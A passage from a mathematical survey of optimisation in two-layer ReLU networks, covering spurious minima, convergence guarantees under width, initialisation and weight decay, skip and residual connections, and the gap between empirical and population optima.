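At the six-neuron minimum, the second term is only about 0.0005 of the total loss of 0.025, and at the three-neuron minimum it is about 0.0001 of 0.0042. The students have matched the linear part almost perfectly, and nearly all the remaining error is in the even part. Adding a skip connection would therefore barely reduce the loss at first. What it changes is which movements of the neurons are free, because the second term becomes

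$$\frac12\Bigl\|\,b-\frac12\Bigl(\sum_j v_j-\sum_i w_i\Bigr)\Bigr\|^2 .$$

For any choice of neurons, some value of $b$ makes the term zero. The local minima of the network with a skip connection are therefore exactly those of $F_C$, with $b$ set to that value.

The main theorem of Zimmermann and colleagues concerns teachers whose outer weights are positive and whose neurons all lie in one plane, in a space of any dimension. If the student has a learned skip connection and at least as many neurons as the teacher, every local minimum with non-negative outer weights has zero loss. The teacher may also have a skip connection.

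To prove it, they suppose that $F_C$ has a spurious minimum and narrow down its possible form. They first show that no student neuron has outer weight zero, since such a neuron could always turn in a direction that lowers the loss. They then show that every student neuron lies in the teacher's plane. Because $|z|/2$ ignores the sign of a neuron, only the line through each weight vector matters, and the problem reduces to how the student's and teacher's lines are arranged around a circle.

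The residual at each angle is the average of the student's error multiplied by the output of a test neuron at that angle. At a stationary point, both the residual and its slope are zero on every student line. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that the residual obeys the same equation as an elastic ring bent by point forces, one for each line. In this analogy, the ring is clamped at the student lines and the teacher lines push it inwards. A gap between neighbouring student lines stays flat if it contains no teacher line and bends if it contains one. The curvature must match on both sides of every clamp, so either all the gaps contain a teacher line or none do, and the second case is impossible at a spurious minimum.

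The bending also means that if two student neurons lie on the same line, tilting them in opposite directions could lower the loss. At a spurious minimum, each student neuron must therefore have its own line, and each gap between these lines must contain a teacher line. This is impossible if the student has more neurons than the teacher. If the widths are equal, the two sets of lines alternate, and Zimmermann and colleagues construct an explicit direction in which the loss curves downwards. Much of this last step came from an AI-assisted proof search. Its trigonometry is intricate, so they leave the details to the complete Lean proof.

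The theorem does not cover the orthogonal teachers of Safran and Shamir, whose six or more neurons do not lie in a plane. Zimmermann and colleagues conjecture that the restriction to a plane is unnecessary, but their argument relies on the order of lines around a circle, which has no obvious counterpart in higher dimensions. The theorem also leaves open whether there are spurious minima at which some of the student's outer weights are negative. It applies to the population risk, but Zimmermann and colleagues extend it to finite samples for minima that are the lowest points within a fixed distance.

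## Conditions under which training reaches a global optimum

How often training ends in a spurious minimum depends on the network's width, initial weights, penalty and architecture. Every convergence theorem makes assumptions about at least one of these. As before, the loss on a finite sample is a sum over its examples.

### Random starts in the two-point example

With inputs $1$ and $-1$ and both labels equal to 1, gradient descent gets stuck when no neuron responds to one of the inputs. Suppose the weights start small, the outer weights are positive, and each inner weight is positive or negative with equal probability. All $m$ neurons then fail to respond to the same input with probability $2\cdot2^{-m}=2^{1-m}$, which is 1/2 for two neurons and about 0.2% for ten. If this happens, training ends $(1-\beta)^2/2$ above the convex optimum. Otherwise, it reaches the optimum. For two or more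 neurons, the optimisation gap averaged over random starts is therefore $2^{-m}(1-\beta)^2$.

Random outer signs make failure more likely. If a neuron starts with $|a_j|\ge|w_j|$, gradient descent with very small steps preserves this inequality, so $a_j$ cannot change sign. A neuron with a negative outer weight can only push an output the wrong way, and it shrinks to zero. Each input now needs a neuron that points towards it and has a positive outer weight. The probability that at least one input lacks such a neuron is $2(3/4)^m-2^{-m}$, which is 87.5% for two neurons and 11% for ten.

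Many of these failed runs end with a neuron at zero, and such a point is a strict saddle. Ma states a guarantee that stochastic gradient descent escapes strict saddles, but the guarantee requires a twice-differentiable objective. The ReLU's kink at zero violates that assumption, and here runs from a sizeable share of all starting points end at a saddle.

### At least as many neurons as examples

Without weight decay, $n$ neurons can be enough to make a stationary point a global optimum. At a stationary point, the derivative with respect to each outer weight is zero, so the residual vector $v$ satisfies $v\cdot(Xw_j)_+=0$ for every neuron. If the vectors $(Xw_j)_+$ span all $n$ dimensions, then $v=0$ and the network fits the labels exactly. This requires $m\ge n$ neurons that respond to the inputs in sufficiently different ways.

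When $m\ge n$, the loss has no spurious valleys, meaning that from any weights some path leads to a global minimum along which the loss never increases. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization* (Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues, 2025) attributes this result to Venturi and colleagues. Wang and colleagues cite the same work for the stronger claim that $m\ge n$ leaves no spurious local minima, which is false for ReLU networks because the trap in the two-point example exists at every width, even without weight decay.

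The inner weights give $d$ more equations per neuron, $a_jX^{\top}D_jv=0$, which suggests that about $n/d$ neurons might be enough. For networks of about this size, Karhadkar and colleagues (cited by Boursier and colleagues) divide the space of weights into regions within which no activation pattern changes, and show that few of the regions contain a differentiable spurious stationary point.

With weight decay, the residuals at the optimum are not zero, so these arguments no longer apply. Wang and colleagues prove that there are no spurious valleys once

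$$m\ \ge\ n+1+m^* ,$$

where $m^*\le n+1$ is the critical width. Their path first reduces the network to at most $n+1$ non-zero neurons while the objective stays constant. At least $m^*$ neurons are now free, which is enough room for an optimal network. Multiply all the weights of the old neurons by $\sqrt{1-t}$ and those of the optimal network by $\sqrt t$, and let $t$ go from 0 to 1. The outputs and the penalty are then weighted averages of their values at the two ends, so the objective is convex in $t$. Its lowest value is at $t=1$, so it cannot rise on the way.

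As in the two-point trap, the first part of this path can be flat, so gradient descent need not follow it.

### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality

Some convergence proofs avoid classifying stationary points by showing that the gradient is large wherever the objective is too high. An objective $F$ with minimum $F^*$ satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality if, for some $\mu>0$ and all weights $\theta$,

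$$\|\nabla F(\theta)\|^2\ \ge\ \mu\,\bigl(F(\theta)-F^*\bigr).$$

At a stationary point the left side is zero, so $F(\theta)\le F^*$, and the point is a global minimum. Under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, $F$ falls at the rate $\|\nabla F\|^2$, so the inequality implies that the excess $F-F^*$ shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\mu t}$. Ma states the corresponding result for finite steps.

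The inequality cannot hold everywhere for the networks considered here, because the all-zero network is always stationary and usually not optimal. Ma adds that the inequality effectively rules out multiple disconnected minima, which networks have because of their symmetries.

It can still hold along the path that training takes. For the squared loss without a penalty, $F=\frac12\|v\|^2$. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the $n$ outputs with respect to the weights, and $\lambda$ the smallest eigenvalue of $JJ^{\top}$. Then

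$$\|\nabla F\|^2=v^{\top}JJ^{\top}v\ \ge\ 2\lambda F ,$$

so a positive lower bound on $\lambda$ during training is enough. In the two-point example, $JJ^{\top}$ is diagonal, with entries

$$\sum_{w_j>0}(w_j^2+a_j^2)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{w_j<0}(w_j^2+a_j^2).$$

If no neuron is active on one of the inputs, one of these sums is empty and $\lambda=0$. If each input has at least one active neuron, we can prove convergence for gradient flow without weight decay, provided every neuron starts with $|w_j|>|a_j|$. Gradient flow keeps each $w_j^2-a_j^2$ constant, so no $w_j$ can reach zero. Each neuron then stays active on the same input, and $\lambda$ stays above the smaller of the two sums of $w_j^2-a_j^2$. The loss therefore falls exponentially to zero, even with only two neurons.

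Conserved quantities also matter in *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training* (2026), which proves that training converges exponentially whenever the initial support gap, a number computed from the starting weights, is positive. The convergence rate is proportional to this gap. In a narrow network, the gap can be zero even if it is positive for the distribution the weights were drawn from, much as two random ReLU neurons can both output zero on the same input. For ReLU networks, *When Both Layers Learn* (2026) proves convergence with only two neurons and both layers training on the same finite set of Gaussian inputs, but the labels must be a linear function of the inputs.

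### Very wide networks and the tangent kernel

For general data, width can keep $\lambda$ away from zero because each neuron adds a positive semidefinite term to $JJ^{\top}$. If the starting weights have a fixed size and the average term is invertible, $\lambda$ grows in proportion to $m$.

A large $\lambda$ also means that the weights barely move. Integrating the inequality shows that gradient flow travels a total distance of at most $\sqrt{2F(0)/\lambda}$. Suppose the neurons start in pairs with opposite outer weights, so that the initial outputs are zero and $F(0)=\frac12\|y\|^2$. The distance then shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$ as the width $m$ grows. In a wide enough network, $J$ hardly changes before the loss is close to zero, so $\lambda$ stays near its starting value, as the argument requires. The network then behaves almost like a linear function of its weights. This is called the neural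 tangent kernel regime, after the matrix $JJ^{\top}$. Wang and colleagues cite proofs of this type by Du, Allen-Zhu and others.

In the kernel regime, the hidden neurons learn very little, and the convergence argument covers only the unpenalised loss. Boursier and colleagues describe how a network with large starting weights trains under a weak penalty. It follows the kernel regime until it nearly fits the data, and weight decay then slowly reshapes the inner weights. In their experiment with 100 neurons and five-dimensional inputs, the network fitted the data after about $10^3$ epochs (passes through the data), but the inner weights kept using all five dimensions until around $10^7$ epochs, when they began to concentrate on fewer.

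### Infinitely many neurons that do move

In the mean-field limit, each of the $m$ neurons contributes only a share $1/m$ of the output, so they must move substantially to fit the labels. As $m$ grows, the network becomes a measure over neurons, and training becomes a continuous flow of that measure. Chizat and Bach's *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* (2018) proves that, under smoothness conditions, if the initial neurons cover all directions and the flow converges, its limit is a global optimum.

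If the limit were not optimal, then by the test for adding a neuron, some direction would correlate with the residuals by more than $\beta$. Small neurons near that direction would grow if their outer weights had the right sign. When a set of neurons covers every direction, a continuous flow keeps every direction covered, so some such neurons would always be present and training could not have settled at that limit. *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (2026) addresses activations without the ReLU's scaling property.

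A finite network has gaps between its neurons, and the limit theorem does not give a width at which these gaps become negligible. In the two-point example with positive outer weights, the share of neurons pointing towards $x=1$ typically differs from one half by about $1/(2\sqrt m)$. At a fixed time during training, the outputs therefore differ from those of the infinite network by order $1/\sqrt m$. This error disappears by the end of training unless one input has no neuron. For linear networks, *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training* shows that a width of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ is enough to keep the support gap within a factor of $1-\varepsilon$ of its infinite-width value with high probability.

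These results are consistent with the three-neuron teacher of Zimmermann and colleagues, for which spurious minima persist at every student width. The valley theorems need more neurons than examples, so they do not apply to population risk, which corresponds to infinitely many examples, at any finite width. The mean-field theorem requires the student's neurons to start in every direction, but at the persistent minimum they point in only three. The kernel argument covers only the neighbourhood of a random start. The two-point trap also exists at every width, but random starts fall into it with probability $2^{1-m}$. The proof that spurious minima exist for the three-neuron teacher does not show whether the probability of reaching them falls as quickly.

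### Weight decay makes the target smaller

Adding a penalty removes most of the optimal weights, although it is often expected to make training easier by making the objective more convex. Eshima and Yamada (2026) calculate in *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape* that, for one-dimensional inputs and wide networks, the global minima form a set of dimension $2m-2$ without a penalty and $m-2$ with one, in a weight space of dimension $2m$.

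Boursier and colleagues measure the consequence by counting regions of constant activation pattern. With weight decay, all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the regions contain a global minimum and no spurious one if $m$ is at least of order

$$\min(n^d,2^n)\,\log(n/\varepsilon).$$

The proof is a coupon-collecting argument. Some optimal network has at most $n+1$ neurons, and a region contains a global minimum if its neurons include all the patterns of that network, with enough copies of each. Random neurons are likely to include them all only when the number of neurons is roughly the number of possible patterns. Because some regions are much larger than others, the fraction of regions that contain a global minimum can differ from the fraction of parameter space they occupy.

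Such a width is impractical, but training on some data needs it to reach a global optimum. Suppose the inputs are orthogonal. A neuron that starts inactive on an input then stays inactive on it, because the other inputs contribute no gradient in that direction and weight decay only moves the neuron towards the activation boundary. An optimal network needs one neuron that is active on every positively labelled input and another that is active on every negatively labelled one. Boursier and colleagues prove that, if weight decay is not too strong, gradient flow on a network of $m$ neurons misses the global optimum with probability at least $1-m2^{-n^*}$, where $n^*$ is the larger of the two class sizes. With 20 positive and 20 negative labels, a network of 1,000 neurons has less than a 0.1% chance of reaching the global optimum.

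They leave open how far above the optimum such a network ends, though they expect the gap to be small. A calculation for the simplest case supports this expectation. With $n$ orthonormal inputs, all labels equal to 1 and a vanishing penalty, the exact fit with the smallest total weight uses one neuron and has total weight $\sqrt n$. If there are instead many neurons with positive outer weights, each active on a random half of the inputs, and they contribute equally, they fit the labels with total weight of about $\sqrt{2n}$. The starting activation patterns therefore allow a network within about 41% of the minimum, although training is not guaranteed to find the best network they allow.

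Small starting weights cause a different failure. For a family of data sets with $n=d\ge3$ and labels from a single linear teacher, Boursier and colleagues prove that the active neurons all align before they grow. With probability at least $1-(3/4)^m$, where $m$ is the width, the trained network computes the same function as a single neuron. It fits the data almost exactly, but for every $m\ge2$ another network has a lower penalised loss. This is compatible with the mean-field theorem, which fixes the distribution of starting weights and then increases the width, because here the width is fixed first and the starting weights are then made as small as necessary.

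Reaching the global optimum can also be undesirable. Eshima and Yamada multiply the network's output by $m^{-a}$ and set $\beta=m^{-\delta}$. If $\delta<a$, then for large $m$ the penalty outweighs any benefit from a neuron, and the only global optimum is the all-zero network. (Their description of the experiments reverses this inequality, but the accompanying condition on $\beta$ is right.) In their tests, stochastic gradient descent collapsed to zero and learned nothing. Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, did not collapse on the same penalised loss, and it learned something despite having a larger optimisation gap.

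### Kim and Pilanci's bound for gradient methods

An approximate guarantee can get by with far fewer patterns. Kim and Pilanci combine two results already described: every stationary point is the optimum of a sampled convex program, and for Gaussian inputs a program with randomly sampled patterns has a value within a factor of order $\sqrt{\log n}$ of the optimum. If the patterns of a trained network are still mostly random, then the objective at a stationary point $\hat\theta$ satisfies, with high probability,

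$$F_n(\hat\theta)\ \le\ C\sqrt{\log 2n}\;P_m .$$

The theorem requires $d$ and $m$ to be sufficiently large, with $n/d$ constant. It also assumes that fewer than half of the initial patterns change before training converges, and that which ones change is purely random.

This requirement is strict because a pattern changes if even one input switches sides. If a neuron turns by $\varphi$ degrees, each Gaussian input switches with probability $\varphi/180$, so the pattern stays the same with probability $(1-\varphi/180)^n$. For $n=300$, that probability drops to one half after a turn of only 0.42 degrees. Kim and Pilanci report that the assumption held for gradient descent on random data and on the MNIST handwritten digits. They also cite a lemma by Li and Liang, but the share of patterns it guarantees will stay unchanged falls as training goes on, so the lemma does not cover a run to convergence.

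Weight decay creates a further difficulty because, at a stationary point, every non-zero neuron with no input on its boundary must satisfy $\|X^{\top}Dv\|=\beta$ exactly. For $n=d=300$, the underlying theorem requires about 13,000 neurons. If more than half of them kept their distinct random patterns, the 300 residuals would have to satisfy more than 6,500 equations, which could happen only by coincidence. Most neurons must therefore change pattern or shrink to zero, and the stationary-point theorem does not use the patterns of zero neurons. With $n=d$, this conflict disappears only beyond roughly 9,000 examples, where the required width can be less than $2n$. The bound is more plausible for networks whose training stops early, when their neurons have barely turned, but those networks are not at stationary points.

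### Skip connections

Changing the architecture can remove bad stationary points at any width. In the two-point example, adding an unpenalised term $bx$ to the output makes every stationary point except the all-zero one global, even with one neuron. The derivative with respect to $b$ is zero at a stationary point, so the two residuals are equal. Any non-zero neuron then brings both residuals to $\beta$, whichever input it points towards. For example, at $\beta=0.5$ a single neuron can contribute 1 at $x=1$ and nothing at $x=-1$, and $b=-0.5$ makes both outputs $0.5$. The objective is 0.75, the same optimal value as without the $bx$ term.

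*Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification* (Drabik, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that classify one-dimensional inputs. The training problem is to find the smallest weights that give $y_if(x_i)\ge1$ on every example, with labels $y_i=\pm1$. If the network has a free skip connection $a_0x+b_0$, every KKT point of this problem (the constrained counterpart of a stationary point) is a global optimum. The theorem requires at least three label changes along the line and a mild condition on the signs of the inputs. The network only needs to be wide enough to fit the labels.

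Their example has labels $1,-1,1,-1$ at the inputs $-2,-1,1,2$. The optimal classifier passes through all four points with slopes $-2$, $1$ and $-2$, and its objective value is the total change of slope, $3+3=6$. Without the skip connection, there are also KKT points with objective values 7 and 11. Adding the skip connection removes them because, as with Gaussian inputs, it absorbs the linear change caused by reversing a neuron. For the logistic loss with sufficiently weak weight decay, Drabik and colleagues prove that every stationary point that classifies all the examples correctly is a global optimum, though training must still reach such a point.

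The skip-connection theorem of Zimmermann and colleagues also describes the minima but does not guarantee that an algorithm converges. They cite a convergence proof by Zhou and colleagues for the same kind of network, but the proof assumes that gradient descent starts from a small loss and that the teacher's neurons are well separated.

### Residual networks and the best linear predictor

Deep networks commonly use skip connections in the form of residual blocks, which add a block's input to its output. The available guarantees for them are weaker: they rule out bad local minima only above a certain level. Shamir (2018), in *Are ResNets Provably Better than Linear Predictors?*, studied a network with one block,

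$$f(x)=w\cdot\bigl(x+Vg(x)\bigr),$$

where $g$ can be a network of any depth. For any loss that is convex and twice differentiable in the output, and under mild smoothness conditions, no local minimum has a higher loss than the best linear predictor.

Let $w^*\cdot x$ be a linear predictor with a lower loss than the network, and suppose $w\ne0$. The main step is to move $w$ in the direction $w^*-w$, and $V$ in the direction $-w\,(w^{*\top}V)/\|w\|^2$. The $w^{*\top}Vg$ terms cancel, and the output changes at the rate $w^*\cdot x-f(x)$, directly towards the linear predictor. Because the loss is convex in the output, the loss falls, so the point is not a local minimum. If $w=0$, Shamir shows that either the gradient is non-zero or the loss curves downwards in some direction.

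How useful this guarantee is depends on the data. In the two-point example, the best linear predictor without a bias is zero, so the guaranteed loss is no better than that of an untrained network. Shamir also notes that the weights might grow without limit during training, and that far from the origin, a point can be almost stationary with a loss well above that of the best linear predictor.

Plain networks lack even this guarantee. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2019), in *Are deep ResNets provably better than linear predictors?*, give six data points with one-dimensional inputs for which no local minimum of a one-neuron plain network is better than the linear fit, while a one-neuron residual network has a minimum that is. In one version, the linear fit has an error of 0.533 and the residual network can reach 0.518 or lower. The comparison slightly favours the residual network, because all six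 inputs are non-negative and a plain network with one more neuron could compute the same function.

Kawaguchi and Bengio (2018), in *Depth with nonlinearity creates no bad local minima in ResNets*, extend the comparison with simpler models to a class of arbitrarily deep residual networks. Yun and colleagues show why a block-by-block proof fails for a chain of several blocks. In their three-point example, the first block makes the data harder to fit linearly, raising the error from 0.32 to 0.38, and the second block then brings it to zero. Yun and colleagues instead prove that, under two conditions, every twice-differentiable stationary point either does at least as well as the best linear predictor or has a direction of negative curvature. The first condition is that the final representation, weighted by the curvature of the loss, varies in every direction. The second is that the first layers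 of all the blocks after the first together ignore at least one direction of their input.

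## How the empirical optimum differs from the population optimum

Reaching the global optimum of the training objective closes the optimisation gap, but that optimum still depends on which examples the sample contains. From here on, losses are averaged over the examples. The penalty added to this average has a fixed strength, so the empirical objective $F_n$ and the population objective $F$ contain the same penalty.

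### The bias of the empirical optimum

For any fixed weights $\theta$, the training objective is correct on average: $\mathbb{E}[F_n(\theta)]=F(\theta)$. Its lowest value is not, because minimising favours weights that suit the accidents of the sample. Mak, Morton and Wood (1999), in *Monte Carlo Bounding Techniques for Determining Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs*, proved this for problems in which a sample average replaces an expectation. Write $P_m^{(n)}$ for the network optimum on $n$ examples. Every sample satisfies $P_m^{(n)}\le F_n(\theta)$ for every $\theta$, so $\mathbb{E}[P_m^{(n)}]\le F(\theta)$. Choosing the $\theta$ with the lowest population objective gives

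$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[P_m^{(n)}\bigr]\ \le\ P_m^{\mathrm{pop}} .$$

They also proved that the bias never grows with the sample. Take $n+1$ examples and leave out each one in turn. The objective on all $n+1$ examples is the average of the $n+1$ objectives that remain, and the minimum of an average is at least the average of the minima. Each of those minima has expectation $\mathbb{E}[P_m^{(n)}]$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[P_m^{(n+1)}\bigr]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[P_m^{(n)}\bigr].$$

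Neither proof uses convexity, so both results hold for networks of any depth. When we predict a fair coin toss with a constant, the expected empirical optimum after $n$ tosses is $\frac18(1-\frac1n)$. This is zero for one toss and $1/12$ for three, and it approaches the population optimum of $1/8$ as $n$ grows.

Without further conditions, such as continuous losses and a closed, bounded set of weights, the second result does not guarantee that the bias disappears. Even with such conditions, *Bias Reduction in Sample-Based Optimization* reports numerical experiments in which the bias shrinks slowly and remains significant in large samples. To reduce the bias, the paper proposes averaging the loss over small random perturbations of the data. With Gaussian perturbations, this turns linear regression into ridge regression, which adds weight decay.

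Mak and colleagues used the bias to get a statistical lower bound on the population optimum. They solved the sampled problem on 30 independent batches and averaged the optimal values. Subtracting this average from a candidate solution's loss on fresh data gives a statistical upper bound on the candidate's excess risk. For a two-layer network, a feasible value of the convex dual can replace each batch's optimal value. If the network can fit each batch almost perfectly, the lower bound is close to zero, so the bound on excess risk is weak.

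### From differences in value to excess risk

The bias concerns the value of the optimum. To bound the population risk of the trained network, let

$$\Delta=\sup_\theta|F_n(\theta)-F(\theta)|$$

be the largest difference between the two objectives. The penalty cancels, so this is also the largest difference between the two risks. Suppose training stopped at $\hat\theta$ with optimisation gap $\varepsilon$, and let $\theta^*$ minimise $F$. Then

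$$F(\hat\theta)\le F_n(\hat\theta)+\Delta\le F_n(\theta^*)+\varepsilon+\Delta\le F(\theta^*)+\varepsilon+2\Delta .$$

The middle step holds because $F_n(\hat\theta)$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest value of $F_n$. The excess is therefore at most $\varepsilon+2\Delta$, or $2\Delta$ at an exact empirical minimum. The two optimal values differ by at most $\Delta$, since each minimiser is also a candidate for the other problem.

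If $\Delta$ tends to zero as the sample grows, the risks converge uniformly over the class, which is a stronger condition than we need. Raising $F_n$ by the same amount at all weights increases $\Delta$ but does not move the minimiser, so the bound can be far too pessimistic even in a very small network.

### Noisy labels at two points

Return to the inputs $1$ and $-1$, with a network of at least two neurons, and suppose each input now has $k$ labels with mean 1 and independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Average the loss over the $k$ labels at each input and add the two inputs together. If $\bar y$ is the mean of the labels at one input and $s^2$ their average squared distance from $\bar y$, the loss there is

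$$\frac1{2k}\sum_{i=1}^k(f-y_i)^2=\frac12(f-\bar y)^2+\frac12s^2 .$$

The network cannot affect $s^2$, so training treats $\bar y$ as the label. As in the noiseless case, the best output is $\bar y-\beta$, provided that $\bar y>\beta$. The input then contributes $\beta\bar y-\frac12\beta^2+\frac12s^2$ to the optimum. The average of $s^2$ is only $\sigma^2(1-\frac1k)$, because $\bar y$ lies closer to the sampled labels than the true mean does. Adding up both inputs gives

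$$\mathbb{E}[\text{empirical optimum}]=2\beta-\beta^2+\sigma^2-\frac{\sigma^2}{k},\qquad \text{population optimum}=2\beta-\beta^2+\sigma^2 .$$

The population objective at the empirical minimiser is also higher than the population optimum. At each input, the minimiser's output differs from the optimal output by $\bar y-1$, which adds $\frac12(\bar y-1)^2$ to the population objective. The total increase over both inputs again averages $\sigma^2/k$. With $\sigma=0.5$, $k=25$ and $\beta=0.5$, the population optimum is 1.00. The empirical optimum averages 0.99, and the population objective at the empirical minimiser averages 1.01.

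For Gaussian noise, the empirical optimum varies between samples with a standard deviation of about 0.086, so in a single sample the sampling gap is almost as likely to be positive as negative. The same variation makes the uniform bound loose. At the population minimiser alone, $F_n$ and $F$ typically differ by about 0.07, so the guarantee $2\Delta$ is at least 0.14, while the true average excess is 0.01.

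These formulas hold while both group means exceed $\beta$. At $\beta=0.5$, a group mean would have to fall five standard deviations to break this condition. At $\beta=0.9$, a fall of one standard deviation is enough, and the best output at that input is then zero. Fixing the output at zero removes some of the noise from the fit, so the average bias shrinks from 0.01 to about 0.0092 and the average excess to about 0.0076.

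### How the bias depends on the number of weights

Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, give a general formula for the sum of the two errors. Let $I$ be the Hessian of the population objective at its minimiser, and $J$ the average outer product of the gradient on one example with itself. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[F(\hat\theta)-F_n(\hat\theta)\bigr]=\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(I^{-1}J)}{n}+o\Bigl(\frac1n\Bigr).$$

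Each example pulls the fitted weights towards values that fit it better, and is then also used to judge the fit. The trace measures this self-influence. In the two-point problem, if we treat a pair of labels, one at each input, as a single example, the formula gives $2\sigma^2/k$, which is exactly the sum of the two errors.

The formula requires an invertible Hessian and an optimisation gap much smaller than $1/n$. With two neurons and $0<\beta<1$, the Hessian is invertible. Adding a third neuron makes it singular, because weight can move between parallel neurons without changing the objective. The formula no longer applies, although the optimal functions and both errors stay the same.

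Yi, Wang and Ma (2020), in *Characterization of Excess Risk for Locally Strongly Convex Population Risk*, also assume positive curvature in every direction at each population minimum. They bound the expected excess risk, up to logarithmic factors and the error of the algorithm, by order $1/n$ if the empirical risk has no spurious minima, and by order $1/\sqrt n$ otherwise. Their theorem for non-convex problems allows the number of weights to grow with $n$, but only up to a fixed multiple of it. (For the related question of stationary points, Ma shows that those of generalised linear models lie within about $\sqrt{d\log n/n}$ of the population minimiser.)

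In linear regression with $d$ weights and $n$ examples, if the true function is linear and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the expected empirical optimum is $\frac{\sigma^2}{2}(1-\frac dn)$. It falls to zero as $d$ increases to $n$, where the bias equals the entire population optimum, $\frac{\sigma^2}{2}$.

### When the network can fit any labels

Zhang and colleagues, who ran the random-label experiments on CIFAR-10, prove that a two-layer ReLU network with $2n+d$ weights can fit any labels on $n$ distinct inputs in $d$ dimensions. One way is to give every neuron the same inner weights $w$, chosen so that the numbers $w\cdot x_i$ are all different, and to place one neuron's threshold just below each of these numbers. If we take the inputs in increasing order of $w\cdot x_i$, each one activates exactly one new neuron, whose outer weight we can set to match the label.

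Without a penalty, the empirical optimum of such a network is zero for a sample of any size, as long as the width grows with the sample. The population risk, however, cannot fall below the noise in the labels. For example, networks trained on CIFAR-10 with random labels reached near-perfect training accuracy but only chance-level test accuracy.

When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only some of the labels, their networks still fitted all the labels, and the test error rose steadily with the share that were corrupted. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 categories, the large convolutional network Inception reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels.

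These results rule out a useful value of $\Delta$ for the full class of networks. The usual measure of a class's flexibility is its Rademacher complexity, the average over random signs $\tau_i=\pm1$ of

$$\sup_f\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\tau_i f(x_i).$$

For classifiers with outputs of $\pm1$, this is 1 if the class can fit every set of signs, and the resulting bound on the error is trivial. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that if the networks effectively came from a simple class, their training error on random labels would have to be high, like their population risk, but it is almost zero. It also cites experiments from 2015 in which test error kept falling as networks grew beyond the size needed to fit the training data.

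### Global minima of different quality

The class contains bad networks even for the true labels. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, found some by choosing a harmful starting point. They made several copies of each training image, blanked out random pixels, gave every copy a random label and trained a network to fit them. Starting from its weights, they then trained on the original images with the true labels. For a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, their results were:

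| Training method | Test accuracy from random weights | Test accuracy after random-label training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain stochastic gradient descent | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With augmentation and weight decay | 94.7% | 94.2% |

Training accuracy was at least 99.99% in every case, so the two networks in the first row have almost the same training error but differ by 29 percentage points in accuracy on new images. Plain gradient descent moved the pretrained weights a distance of only about 0.2 times their final length, compared with 0.95 from a random start, so it seems to have changed the bad network only enough to fit the new labels.

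Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation matters far more than researchers had thought, but their table only partly supports this. Momentum, which carries over part of the previous step, adds no penalty, yet it almost closes the gap between the two starting points on its own. Zhang and colleagues had found that regularisation helps only modestly from ordinary random starts. In a smaller Inception network trained on CIFAR-10 with the true labels, weight decay raised test accuracy from 85.75% to 86.03%. The two findings are compatible because random starts already keep plain gradient descent away from the worst minima.

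### Limiting the norm instead of the width

A limit on the size of the weights can make $\Delta$ small at any width. Bach considers all two-layer networks whose total outer weight is at most $\delta$, with inner weights rescaled to a fixed length. If the loss changes by at most $G$ per unit change in the output, then for ReLU neurons and a Euclidean norm on the inner weights,

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta]\ \le\ \frac{4G\delta}{\sqrt n}.$$

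The proof first replaces the population by a second sample and swaps examples between the two at random. This bounds $\Delta$ by the largest correlation between the losses and random signs. Since the loss has slope at most $G$, we can pass from losses to outputs. The output is linear in the outer weights, so the best network with total weight $\delta$ does no better than a single neuron of weight $\delta$, and the width drops out. The ReLU has slope at most 1, which reduces that neuron to a linear function. What remains is the length of $\sum_i\tau_ix_i$, which grows only like $\sqrt n$ because the random signs mostly cancel. (The last step loses a factor of $\sqrt2$, so the constant should be somewhat larger than 4.)

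By the same argument, a network with total weight $\delta$ can have a correlation of at most order $\delta/\sqrt n$ with random ±1 labels. An exact fit needs a correlation of 1, so fitting random labels takes a total weight of at least order $\sqrt n$, whereas fitting true labels from a fixed small teacher takes only a constant amount.

Bach chooses $\delta$ to balance this bound against the error from excluding functions with larger norm. The resulting bounds on the excess risk shrink at the following rates, where the last column ignores logarithms.

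| Function that produces the labels | Rate | Data needed to halve the bound, for $d=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Any function with bounded slope | $n^{-1/(d+3)}\log n$ | 8,192 times as much |
| Depends on a 2-dimensional projection of the input | $n^{-1/5}\log n$ | 32 times |
| Sum of functions of one projection each | $n^{-1/4}\log n$ | 16 times |
| Two-layer ReLU network of fixed size | $n^{-1/2}$ | 4 times |

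A network can thus benefit from simple structure even if we don't know the relevant directions in advance. Kernel methods fix the inner weights and penalise the squares of the outer ones. Bach's corresponding bounds for these methods keep the slow first rate for all the non-linear cases except functions with a small kernel norm. All these rates assume we can minimise the convex objective, which involves the NP-hard search for new neurons.

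Weight decay limits the norm indirectly. The optimal network has an objective no higher than that of the zero network, so its total outer weight is at most the loss at zero divided by $\beta$. For the logistic loss and $\beta=0.01$, this gives $\delta\le69$, and the bound $4\delta/\sqrt n$ falls below 0.1 only after about 7.7 million examples. If we sum the loss over examples instead of averaging it and keep $\beta$ constant, the penalty per example weakens as $n$ grows. The guaranteed limit on $\delta$ then rises in proportion to $n$, so the bound gets worse with more data.

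### The preference of gradient descent

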